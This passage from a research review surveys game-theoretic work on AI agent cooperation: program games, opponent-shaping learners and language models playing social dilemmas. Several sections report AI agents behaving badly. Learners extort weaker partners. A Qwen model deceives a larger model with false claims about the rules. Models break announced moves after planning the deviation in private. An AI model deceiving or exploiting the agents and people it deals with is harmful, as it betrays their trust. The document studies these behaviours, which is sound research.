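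*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which also tests language models that receive similarity scores, models the choice from the agent's own point of view. It assumes that if one player changes its strategy, the other makes the same change with probability b. At b = 0, the equilibria are the usual Nash equilibria. At b = 1, the players are exact copies and can cooperate. Suppose that, under the running payoffs, a player starts to defect occasionally. It gains 2 each time it defects, but with probability b its opponent starts to defect equally often, and the player loses 3 each time the opponent does so. Cooperation is stable if 3b ≥ 2, or b ≥ 2/3. The threshold for δ under tit for tat is also 2/3.

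Such a high b may be hard to justify for deployed agents. Exact copies would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Two firms that use one company's model will usually give it different instructions, which may determine whether it cooperates.

### Revealing private information on conditions

So far the players have been uncertain only about each other's programs. They may also have private information about their own situation, and revealing it can be risky. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, illustrates this with two countries disputing territory. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, but country 1 doesn't.

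Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 in a war, whoever wins. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it expects 0.6 from war if strong and 0.2 if weak. Country 1 can offer 0.6, which country 2 will always accept, or 0.2, which it will accept only if it is weak. If country 1 thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below 2/3, it does better on average with the low offer. A strong country 2 then goes to war, and the two countries together waste 0.2.

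Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. Country 1 would raise its offer only to 0.6, the amount that country 2 already expected from war. Country 2 keeps the inspectors out because it would gain nothing from the inspection and might be attacked.

A conditional commitment solves the problem. Country 2 reveals its information only if country 1 has bound itself to leave the weak point alone and to give a strong country 2 a share of, say, 0.7. Country 1 then keeps 0.3, more than the 0.2 it expects from fighting a strong opponent. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such commitments can support every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself, given what it knows. The agreement doesn't have to remove the temptation to lie about one's strength,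 because each side can verify what the other reveals.

They also built a program version from ε-grounded FairBot. Here, "cooperating" means revealing one's information and taking the agreed action. The program sometimes cooperates without checking the others, which makes it slightly exploitable. With ε = 0.01, an opponent can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by deviating.

Any program game faces the risk of fake code, but here sharing the real code might also reveal the information a player wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private information in a separate module. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what both sides have agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current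 AI system or human institution is transparent enough for the full scheme, and they present it as an ideal for research to aim at.

### Responding by degrees

Neural networks usually change through small adjustments to their parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) presents a model that fits this better than a library of separate programs. Agents have full access to each other's parameters, but each agent's behaviour may depend only weakly on the other agents' parameters.

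In the simplest version, each player i chooses one number, θᵢ, between −5 and 5. Its probability of cooperating is σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where θⱼ is the other player's number and σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. The coupling γ sets how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number, with no response when γ is 0.

Suppose both numbers are 0, so each player cooperates half the time, and A considers raising its number slightly. For each unit by which A's probability of cooperating rises, A loses 2 if B cooperates and 1 if B defects, or 1.5 on average. B's probability of cooperating rises by γ units. A gains 3 from B's cooperation if A cooperates and 4 if A defects, or 3.5 on average. So A benefits from raising its number if 3.5γ > 1.5, or γ > 3/7 (about 0.43).

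Todorov and colleagues tested this with gradient ascent, in which each player repeatedly adjusts its number in the direction that raises its own payoff. When the numbers started near zero, the players moved towards defection if γ was low and towards cooperation if it was high, with the switch at a γ close to 3/7.

The threshold applies only near that starting point. Close to full cooperation, A loses 2 and gains 3γ, so the gain exceeds the loss only if γ is above 2/3. Even then, A may still do better by making a large change. At γ = 0.7, if B chooses 5, A gets about 3.9 by choosing −5 but only about 3 by choosing 5. Learning can therefore lead players towards a cooperative outcome that isn't an equilibrium. At γ = 1.5, full cooperation is an equilibrium.

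However, with γ = 1.5 and B at 5, A still cooperates 92% of the time if it chooses −5, the lowest number allowed, so it cannot submit anything like DefectBot against such an opponent. The strong coupling both rewards cooperation and prevents A from defecting, which means the responsiveness that would need explaining in real agents is partly built into the model.

Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn how strongly to respond, using a small neural network in place of the fixed formula. The players reached high payoffs when the coupling started at 1.5, but did not reliably find cooperation when they started with no sensitivity to either number. Each starting condition had only five runs, but Oesterheld and colleagues had similar trouble with similarity scores. Their networks generally learned to defect unless they first practised cooperating with copies of themselves. An agent gains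 by responding to its partner's code only if the partner responds as well, so two agents that start out unresponsive have little reason to change.

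## Experiments with agents that learn by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Two such agents can play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma thousands of times, each rewarded with its own payoff. If the continuation probability is high, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium they could learn, but they usually learn to defect.

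### Why independent learners defect

An independent learner treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment. At each step, it makes a small change to its policy that would raise its own payoff if the other player's policy stayed the same. It does not account for the other player also learning, or for how its own actions affect what the other player learns.

A simplified example shows how this goes wrong. In a very long game, suppose A always defects after B defects, and cooperates with probability c after B cooperates. B cooperates with probability q in every round. Under the running payoffs, the averages per round are:

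A: 1 + 4q − cq − cq²

B: 1 − q + 4cq − cq²

Suppose A returns cooperation with probability c and B cooperates with probability q, with c and q both starting at 1/2. With q held fixed, A's average payoff falls by 0.75 for each unit increase in c, so A learns to return cooperation less often. B at first gains by cooperating more, but only because A sometimes cooperates in return. Once c has dropped to about a third, B gains by cooperating less, and both players gradually learn to defect. A's learning rule does not account for the effect that lowering c has on B's behaviour.

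In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) studied agents that used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. All of them learned to play optimally against tit for tat, which follows a fixed rule. They had much more trouble against another learner, because its behaviour changed as it learned.

Two decades later, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, ran the experiment with agents that followed the exact slope of their expected payoff. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector got 0 and the other player −3. Over 50 runs, independent learners averaged −1.98. With these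 payoffs, grim trigger supports cooperation at any δ of at least 1/2. The experiment used the equivalent of 0.96, so a cooperative equilibrium was easily available, but the learners did not reach it.

### Learning that anticipates learning

Foerster and colleagues proposed a remedy called LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"). A LOLA agent estimates its payoff after the other player's next learning step, taking into account that its own policy affects that step. This was the start of opponent shaping, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines as acting to manipulate another player's learning and later behaviour.

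If each player has one adjustable number, θ₁ for A and θ₂ for B, and their expected payoffs are V₁ and V₂, the LOLA update for A is:

change in θ₁ = α · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + αη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here α is the size of A's steps and η is the size of the step that A expects from B. The first term is the independent learner's update. The second term multiplies how much A gains if B's number rises by how much a rise in A's number strengthens B's incentive to raise its own. With many parameters, vectors and matrices replace the single numbers.

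In the example above, θ₁ is c and θ₂ is q. At the starting point, A gains 3 for each unit increase in q, and each unit increase in c raises B's incentive to cooperate by 3. The two terms sum to α(−0.75 + 9η). If A expects B to use a step size η above 1/12, A now learns to return cooperation more often.

Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, close to full cooperation, and their play was consistent with tit for tat 81% of the time. When they had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, their average fell to −1.17. When a LOLA agent played an independent learner, it scored higher (−1.28) than its partner (−1.54), and both did better than two independent learners playing each other. A player did better with LOLA than with independent learning, whichever of the two methods the other player used.

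Foerster and colleagues then used the Coin Game, a social dilemma in which cooperating takes a series of moves. A red agent and a blue agent move around a 3 × 3 grid where one coin, red or blue, appears at a time. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both agents take every coin they can reach, on average half the coins they take are the other's colour, so their expected combined score is zero. If each takes only coins of its own colour, every coin taken adds a point to the combined score.

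Independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents had access to each other's exact parameters, about 80% of the coins they collected were their own colour, for a combined gain of 0.6 points per coin. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, the share fell to about 60% and the gain to 0.2. Competing firms would rarely share their models' parameters, so the results with estimated parameters are more relevant.

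LOLA is also inconsistent, because each agent assumes that the other is an independent learner even when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because LOLA agents expect to shape others without adapting to being shaped. This does little harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma but can be disastrous in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that two LOLA agents averaged about −86 in a version where a crash gave each player −100.

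### Learners that can predict each other

Programs that simulate each other can cooperate even in a single round. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) tested whether transparency also helps agents that learn. Like Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, each agent could predict the other's move and respond to it, but had to act without predicting at least 0.1% of the time. The agents learned how often to predict, how to respond to predicted cooperation and defection, and what to do without a prediction. ε-grounded FairBot was itself one of the possible strategies.

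Transparent independent learners still learned to defect. Hutter then started them close to ε-grounded FairBot, with a 95% chance of cooperating if they predicted cooperation and a 5% chance if they predicted defection. They cooperated at first, but cooperation began to break down after a few hundred steps.

The existence theorems don't guarantee that learners will keep cooperating. Against an exact ε-grounded FairBot, a program that always cooperates earns as much as another ε-grounded FairBot, so a player loses nothing by drifting towards unconditional cooperation. If the opponent occasionally makes mistakes, unconditional cooperation does slightly better because it avoids chains of simulated retaliation. Hutter's learners drifted this way and predicted less often, which weakened the other player's reason to cooperate and made defection advantageous.

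LOLA prevented the drift. With payoffs of 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection, two transparent LOLA agents with random starting policies averaged about 29 in the single-round game. So transparency and opponent shaping together produced cooperation where transparency alone had failed. The average fell to about 24 when each agent expected the other to take learning steps 30 times larger than it really did.

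In Chicken, the same combination gave worse results. The players disagree about which equilibrium is best, and a learner could push its opponent towards the learner's preferred one. An agent that expected moderately large steps averaged 33, while its opponent, which expected smaller steps, got about 10. In some versions of the learning rule, both agents kept going straight because each expected the other to give way. Hutter's cooperative result is therefore weak evidence about bargaining, where two agents want a deal but prefer different terms.

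### Shaping over many steps

Lu and colleagues developed M-FOS ("model-free opponent shaping") to plan across a hundred learning steps, whereas LOLA looks only one step ahead. M-FOS plays an outer game in which each turn is a complete repeated game, followed by the opponent's learning update. It chooses a new policy after each turn, and its reward is the total over all the turns. It doesn't need a model of how the opponent learns, although in the simple games its input included the opponent's current policy.

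This made M-FOS very good at exploitation. With the same payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, it averaged −0.51 against an independent learner, which got −2.14, less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS played tit for tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection faster than the learner could adjust. Against an opponent that always played its best reply, M-FOS came close to the extortion strategies of Press and Dyson, although nobody had programmed them in.

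M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. Foerster and colleagues had found that a version of LOLA built to anticipate other LOLA agents gained nothing against them, but had warned that a broader search might find a weakness. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better result for each match-up. M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variants. When M-FOS was trained with a standard gradient-based method, both agents scored about −1.

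Two M-FOS agents, trained first against independent learners and then gradually against each other, scored −1.01 each and played roughly tit for tat. In the Coin Game, two M-FOS agents scored about 21 each, while an M-FOS agent playing an independent learner scored 44 and the learner scored −25. Shaping can thus lead agents to cooperate with equals and exploit less sophisticated agents. A firm that deployed a simple learning agent among shapers might do worse than if its agent had never learned.

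### Why the mix of partners matters

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explained why it helps to start training against independent learners. Their "learning-aware" agents remember many successive games, so they can see a partner's behaviour change as the partner learns. When trained against independent learners, these agents learned to extort them. When two such agents then met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both became cooperative.

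Learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate when they trained in a mixed group with independent learners. When they trained only with each other, they remained in mutual defection. They had no one whose learning they could observe, so they could not discover from experience that rewarding cooperation encourages more of it. In the mixed group, unconditional defection by everyone is not an equilibrium, because an agent can gain by extorting the independent learners.

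The same account explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent models the other agent as an independent learner that starts from its current policy. If the LOLA agent looks only a few steps ahead, the modeled learner still behaves much like another shaper, and the agents cooperate. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA agents look 20 steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both got low payoffs.

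COALA-PG, the learning rule developed by Meulemans and colleagues, also corrects an error in how earlier methods assigned credit. An independent learner usually updates after a batch of games, so a move in one game affects how that learner later plays in all of them. COALA-PG accounts for this wider effect. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same neural network with the M-FOS rule, which gives too much weight to the current game, the whole group ended up defecting. Cooperation was therefore sensitive to technical details unrelated to the agents' incentives.

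Results were similar in CleanUp-lite, where two agents harvest apples that grow faster if someone spends time cleaning a river. Either agent can leave the cleaning to the other or "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by other methods, and zapped each other less. When paired with independent learners, COALA-PG agents left most of the cleaning to them.

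### Cooperation without special machinery

The methods above give agents special rules or extra-long memories to deal with a partner's learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that ordinary reinforcement learning could be enough if the partners were varied. Their agents were small neural networks that could see the full history of the current game. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents whose five cooperation probabilities were chosen at random. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

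To do well, an agent had to work out its opponent's strategy from the first few moves and adapt within the same game. This is in-context learning, which also lets a language model pick up a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. But an agent that adapts to its opponent can also be extorted. Weis and colleagues tested each step separately. Agents trained only against the random opponents learned to find the best reply during a game. New agents trained against these adaptive agents learned to extort them. When two of these extortioners trained together, they moved towards cooperation.

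Agents that trained with the full mix of partners learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect against each other when Weis and colleagues either removed the random opponents or told each agent at the start what kind of opponent it faced and, for a random opponent, the probabilities it played by. This extra information prevented cooperation because the agents no longer had to learn to probe their opponents and adapt.

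Weis and colleagues suggest that this is a scalable route to cooperation, since language models already learn in context and train on varied material. But their evidence comes from much simpler agents. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, a length chosen because small networks treat it as endless. More capable agents might learn to count the rounds, and cooperation could then break down, starting from the last round. When two extortioners trained with a standard algorithm, some pairs began to cooperate but later returned to defection.

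### Language models trained on social dilemmas

Unlike these networks, a language model starts with habits learned from human text, which are often cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether such habits persist through reinforcement learning. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with each model playing against itself and rewarded with its own payoff. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they called the actions A and B and left out the game's name so the models would be less likely to recognise it.

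They also designed a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each round, both players are privately dealt rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The players send one message each, then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests. Each player averages 50 per round if they always let the winner take all the coins, and 27.5 if both always demand all ten.

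Every model became greedy in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated somewhat at first but stopped during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins. Each model was learning to earn more, and no developer had set out to make it greedy.

Rewarding the models for the sum of both players' payoffs made them cooperative, and two such models averaged 49.9 in Trust-and-Split. But generosity alone left them open to exploitation. Against a greedy model, they got 17.5 while their opponent got 50.6.

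Piche and colleagues had more success with Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that takes little enough compute to use with language models. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out for a player than that player's average. Ordinary training reinforces an agent's actions in proportion to its own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, the partner's advantage multiplied by a running total of the agent's own recent advantages. The agent therefore learns to help its partner when it has been doing well itself and to hurt its partner when it has been doing badly. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, but running the trained agent doesn't.

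The resulting Qwen agents had an average payoff of 2.96 per round when playing each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 1 for agents trained without the extra term. The table gives average payoffs in Trust-and-Split.

| Agent | With its own kind | Against greedy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own payoff (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum of payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

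Agents trained with Advantage Alignment thus gained somewhat less from cooperation but were much better protected. They were not entirely fair, since they scored 44.9 against the generous models, which scored 37.1.

A harder test is to train a new agent to exploit a fixed opponent. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, set to a low level of reasoning. The Qwen model learned to claim, for example, that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved more coins, and the larger model accepted this. When the fixed opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new learner found no way to exploit it and ended up cooperating.

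The method is still unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. They also cite Segura and colleagues (2025), who used opponent shaping to train language models that steer others into exploitable positions, so the technique can promote exploitation as well as cooperation.

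These tests mainly changed the partner while keeping the game the same, so they don't show whether an agent that learns to reciprocate in one game will do so in another. The best-known evidence comes from Tennant and colleagues, who trained language models with moral rewards, some utilitarian (based on overall welfare) and others deontological (based on rules of conduct). The trained models carried their behaviour over to similar games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that training was long and the test games closely resembled the training games, so the result doesn't establish that the models had learned a general principle.

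*MoralReason* also criticises this approach for rewarding only the final choice, not the reasoning behind it. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (October 2026) found a related problem in games with hidden roles, where players must work out who is on their side and influence a vote. Rewarding models only for winning did not reliably teach them to play well, because the final result gives little information about which statements helped. Models improved when the reward also covered how well they read and influenced other players. These skills could help agents cooperate, but they would also help an agent deceive its partners.

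## Experiments in which language models choose the moves

Most firms that deploy AI agents will describe the job to a general-purpose language model in a prompt and let it decide what to do, without first training it on social dilemmas. Many researchers have tested how such models play repeated games without further training. The results vary a great deal with the model and the wording of the prompt.

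### The usual design

A typical prompt contains two options, the payoffs for each outcome, a list of both players' earlier moves, and a request for the next move. The experimenter's software scores the round, adds the result to the history and prompts the model again. The partner may be a copy of the model, a different model, a fixed strategy such as tit for tat, or a person. Some prompts give the number of rounds, some give a probability of stopping, and some indicate only that there will be several rounds.

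Most studies report a cooperation rate. It is hard to infer a model's strategy from this rate alone, because an unconditional cooperator and a grim-trigger player both score 100% when each plays a copy of itself. Many researchers therefore also measure how often a model cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round.

Pal and colleagues asked a model for its move in the first round and after each of the four possible previous rounds, which they described to it. They repeated each request 50 times. This let them calculate how the resulting strategy would do against any opponent. In the prompt, they called the actions L and R and asked for a single letter with no explanation.

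### Forgiving and unforgiving models

The belief that language models are unusually nice players comes from research on early models. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, released between 2022 and 2024, in 100-round games against opponents that defected at random, some rarely and some often. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and seldom retaliated if the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated.

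A player cannot influence an opponent that moves at random, so defection earned the most points in every round. The forgiving models therefore lost points by cooperating, although they had not been told in the prompt that their opponent was random.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models from 2022 and 2023. The models played 1,224 ten-round games, 63 of them from the Prisoner's Dilemma family, and the prompt gave the number of rounds. GPT-4 cooperated with a copy of itself in every round. But when a program defected only in the first round, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again.

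GPT-4 earned more points by continuing to defect than it would have by forgiving the other player at once. Mutual cooperation earned 8 points per round and defecting against a cooperator earned 10, so GPT-4 finished the game with 90 points instead of 72. When the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again.

Pal and colleagues tested five models released in 2024 and 2025. With the neutral prompt, all five always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and four always cooperated in the first round. They responded differently to defection. GPT-4o played grim trigger. Llama 3.3 cooperated about a quarter of the time after a partner exploited it, much like generous tit for tat. Claude Sonnet 4 defected after being exploited but cooperated after every other outcome.

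Like win-stay lose-shift, Claude's strategy is vulnerable to constant defection, so it is not in equilibrium with itself if the game has any chance of ending. It still won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues held among the five models' strategies, where most opponents were cooperative.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments, mostly between language models and classic strategies such as tit for tat. The models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a written reason for each. In the last tournament, three small models from 2024 and 2025 played one another and two simple programs. After a partner had exploited it, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in the next round 63% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 47% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9%. Language models therefore differ in how readily they cooperate, even when they are similar in size and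 age.

### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares four developers' reasoning and non-reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model played the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times. The table shows how many times each model cooperated.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
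|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 | 96 |

Reasoning made OpenAI's and Google's models cooperate much less. It had little effect on Claude, which still cooperated almost every time. DeepSeek V3 hardly ever cooperated, even without reasoning.

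Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps before it decided whether to contribute to a shared pot. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% with no intermediate steps to 33% with 15. But GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and in one example the last step included an instruction to "ensure self-interest". Some of the drop may therefore come from the content of the steps rather than their number.

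In game theory, defection is the rational choice in a one-round dilemma, so these results could simply mean that reasoning models understand the game better. The results for repeated games are more worrying. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 agents play in groups of four for ten rounds, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of only GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less too. Users who copied whichever agent in their group had earned more would therefore choose o1, even though it lowers the group's earnings.

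*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in groups of seven. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60% and its members shared it equally, so in a pool of seven an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each one it put in. Agents could also join an institution whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4.

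OpenAI's o3-mini, however, cooperated more at higher reasoning settings. It contributed 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although its contributions became much more erratic at the high setting.

Turning reasoning off no longer restores cooperation. In the 2026 experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, recent models defected in one-round dilemmas with or without reasoning, and only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. The instructions may also explain part of the change since 2025, because Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal.

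### Does the chance of another round matter?

In theory, cooperation should depend on δ, the chance that another round follows. Evidence on whether it does for language models seems contradictory. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) took an experiment originally run on people, repeated it with six models from 2024 and early 2025, and found that δ had almost no effect. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that models often discuss the game's length in their written reasons, and that one model changed its play drastically in response. The table shows cooperation rates from both studies.

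| Player | Values of δ | Cooperation at each value |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0, 0.5, 0.75 | 9%, 27%, 38% |
| Six models, average | 0, 0.5, 0.75 | 33%, 38%, 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0, 0.5, 0.75 | 100%, 100%, 99% |
| GPT-4o | 0, 0.5, 0.75 | 31%, 48%, 37% |
| o1 | 0, 0.5, 0.75 | 3%, 9%, 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25, 0.75, 0.9 | 2%, 77%, 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25, 0.75, 0.9 | 96%, 87%, 88% |

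The first five rows come from Zheng and colleagues and the last two from Payne and Alloui-Cros.

Models can mention the horizon without acting on it, which explains part of the disagreement. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the written reasons. The two OpenAI models in the tournaments, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, together mentioned the length of the game in about three quarters of their reasons, yet they cooperated more often when they did so (91%) than when they didn't (84%). In one case GPT-4o-mini noted that the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round but cooperated to build trust, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash defected on the basis of the same information.

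The range of δ matters too. With the running payoffs, which Payne and Alloui-Cros also used, grim trigger supports cooperation when δ is at least 1/2. At their δ of 0.25, a player facing grim trigger would expect about 5.3 points from always defecting and 4 from cooperating. Pal and colleagues used the same payoffs but tested only values from 0.5 to 0.99. Tewolde and colleagues found that varying δ between 0.7 and 0.9 had no effect on repeated play, but both values are above the threshold, which was again 1/2.

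Insensitivity within those ranges isn't necessarily a mistake. In the study by Pal and colleagues, Llama 3.3 played grim trigger at every stated value of δ, which is an equilibrium at all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as δ fell, as theory predicts, but they still played worse than Llama 3.3 because their strategies were not equilibria.

Zheng and colleagues tested values of δ on both sides of the threshold, which is about 0.54 for their payoffs, so a narrow range can't explain their result. Their models also wrote out reasons before choosing, as Payne and Alloui-Cros's did. The most obvious remaining difference is the choice of models. Zheng and colleagues didn't test any from Google, and Gemini models responded to δ in both of the other studies that tested values of 0.5 or below. Zheng and colleagues' prompt also told the models that they were undergraduates in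 an experiment, which may have encouraged the models to imitate people.

Mentioning further rounds, even to rule them out, seems to affect some models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 38% of the time when the game was described as having exactly one round and 100% of the time when it was described as having no chance of a second, although the two games are the same. For the six models together, the rates were 16% and 33%, and the two Claude models account for nearly all of that difference.

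The cooperation rates that Payne and Alloui-Cros report also need careful interpretation. At δ = 0.25, about three quarters of all moves are first moves, when there is no earlier defection to punish. This may explain much of GPT-4o-mini's apparent rise to 96%. It can't explain Gemini's fall to 2%, because Gemini was defecting from the start. Higher-scoring agents multiplied during that tournament, and by the end the number of Gemini copies had grown from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o-mini had died out. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

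Some models respond strongly to δ and others hardly at all. Several experiments would have missed a response because they never tested short enough games. A better test would give the same models the same prompt over the full range of δ, and vary the payoffs so that the threshold moves.

Announcing when a game will end gives a simpler test, because defection dominates in the last round. When Pal and colleagues told five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, four cooperated to the end and the fifth, GPT-5, defected only in the last round. Backward induction implies defecting from the first round, but no model did this.

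### Familiar games, wording and goals

Most researchers try to keep models from playing the Prisoner's Dilemma from memory by giving the actions neutral names, such as J and F in the experiments of Akata and colleagues. This is a weak control when the payoffs are still 3, 0, 5 and 1, the most common in the literature. Tewolde and colleagues found that, of four social dilemmas, models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they suspect that its simplicity or its frequency in the training data helped.

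Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory can't explain their results, because they varied the stopping probability and had models play other models, which earlier literature had not covered. No model could look up the winning strategy, but it could remember the general rule that short games favour defection. Their evidence makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but it doesn't show that a model would reason as well in a game nobody has written about.

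Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem. Akata and colleagues changed the order of the options, their labels, the units of payment and the cover story, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version. This shows that one pattern in one model was robust to these changes, but not that the same would be true of other models or other changes.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models play differently when every payoff in a game is multiplied by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This scaling leaves the game's equilibria unchanged, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should behave the same way at every scale. Five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20, played 10,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves in five languages. Cooperation changed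 substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, so an average across models would have hidden much of the effect.

Each prompt also told the model that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. When the payoffs were scaled up, Claude and Gemini instead cooperated more if the prompt called them cooperative. It is hard to see what stable preference could produce this pattern.

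The effect of scale also depended on the language. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), an earlier study with the same software, had found that models often reversed their behaviour between English and Vietnamese. Some of the differences between languages may come from the translations. The payoffs in Han and colleagues' game were penalties, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts told the models to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five language versions as different prompts rather than exact translations.

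Instructions about the goal can matter more than any of the factors above. Pal and colleagues added one sentence at a time to their neutral prompt. With "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched from cooperating conditionally to defecting almost always. "Be a saint" made four of the five models cooperate unconditionally. Constant defection is a poor way to maximise points in a repeated game with a high δ against a partner who reciprocates, so the three models that defected apparently treated the sentence as a cue to play selfishly, without accounting for later rounds.

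Experiments without a stated goal therefore measure a model's habits, while experiments that state one measure how well the model pursues it, along with whatever else the model reads into the instruction. Firms will usually give their agents some goal, so experiments with a stated goal are more relevant to deployment, but a firm's instructions will rarely be as short as "maximise your points".

### Promises and messages

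Deployed agents will usually be able to talk to each other. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make the moves they announce. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude never broke an announcement in a game where the reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but it broke 62% of them in a game where one player had to volunteer to take a loss. Llama broke between 10% and 98.6% of its announcements, depending on the game. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had already described the deviation in their private plans more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that these plans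 are text written by the model and may not reflect how it decides.

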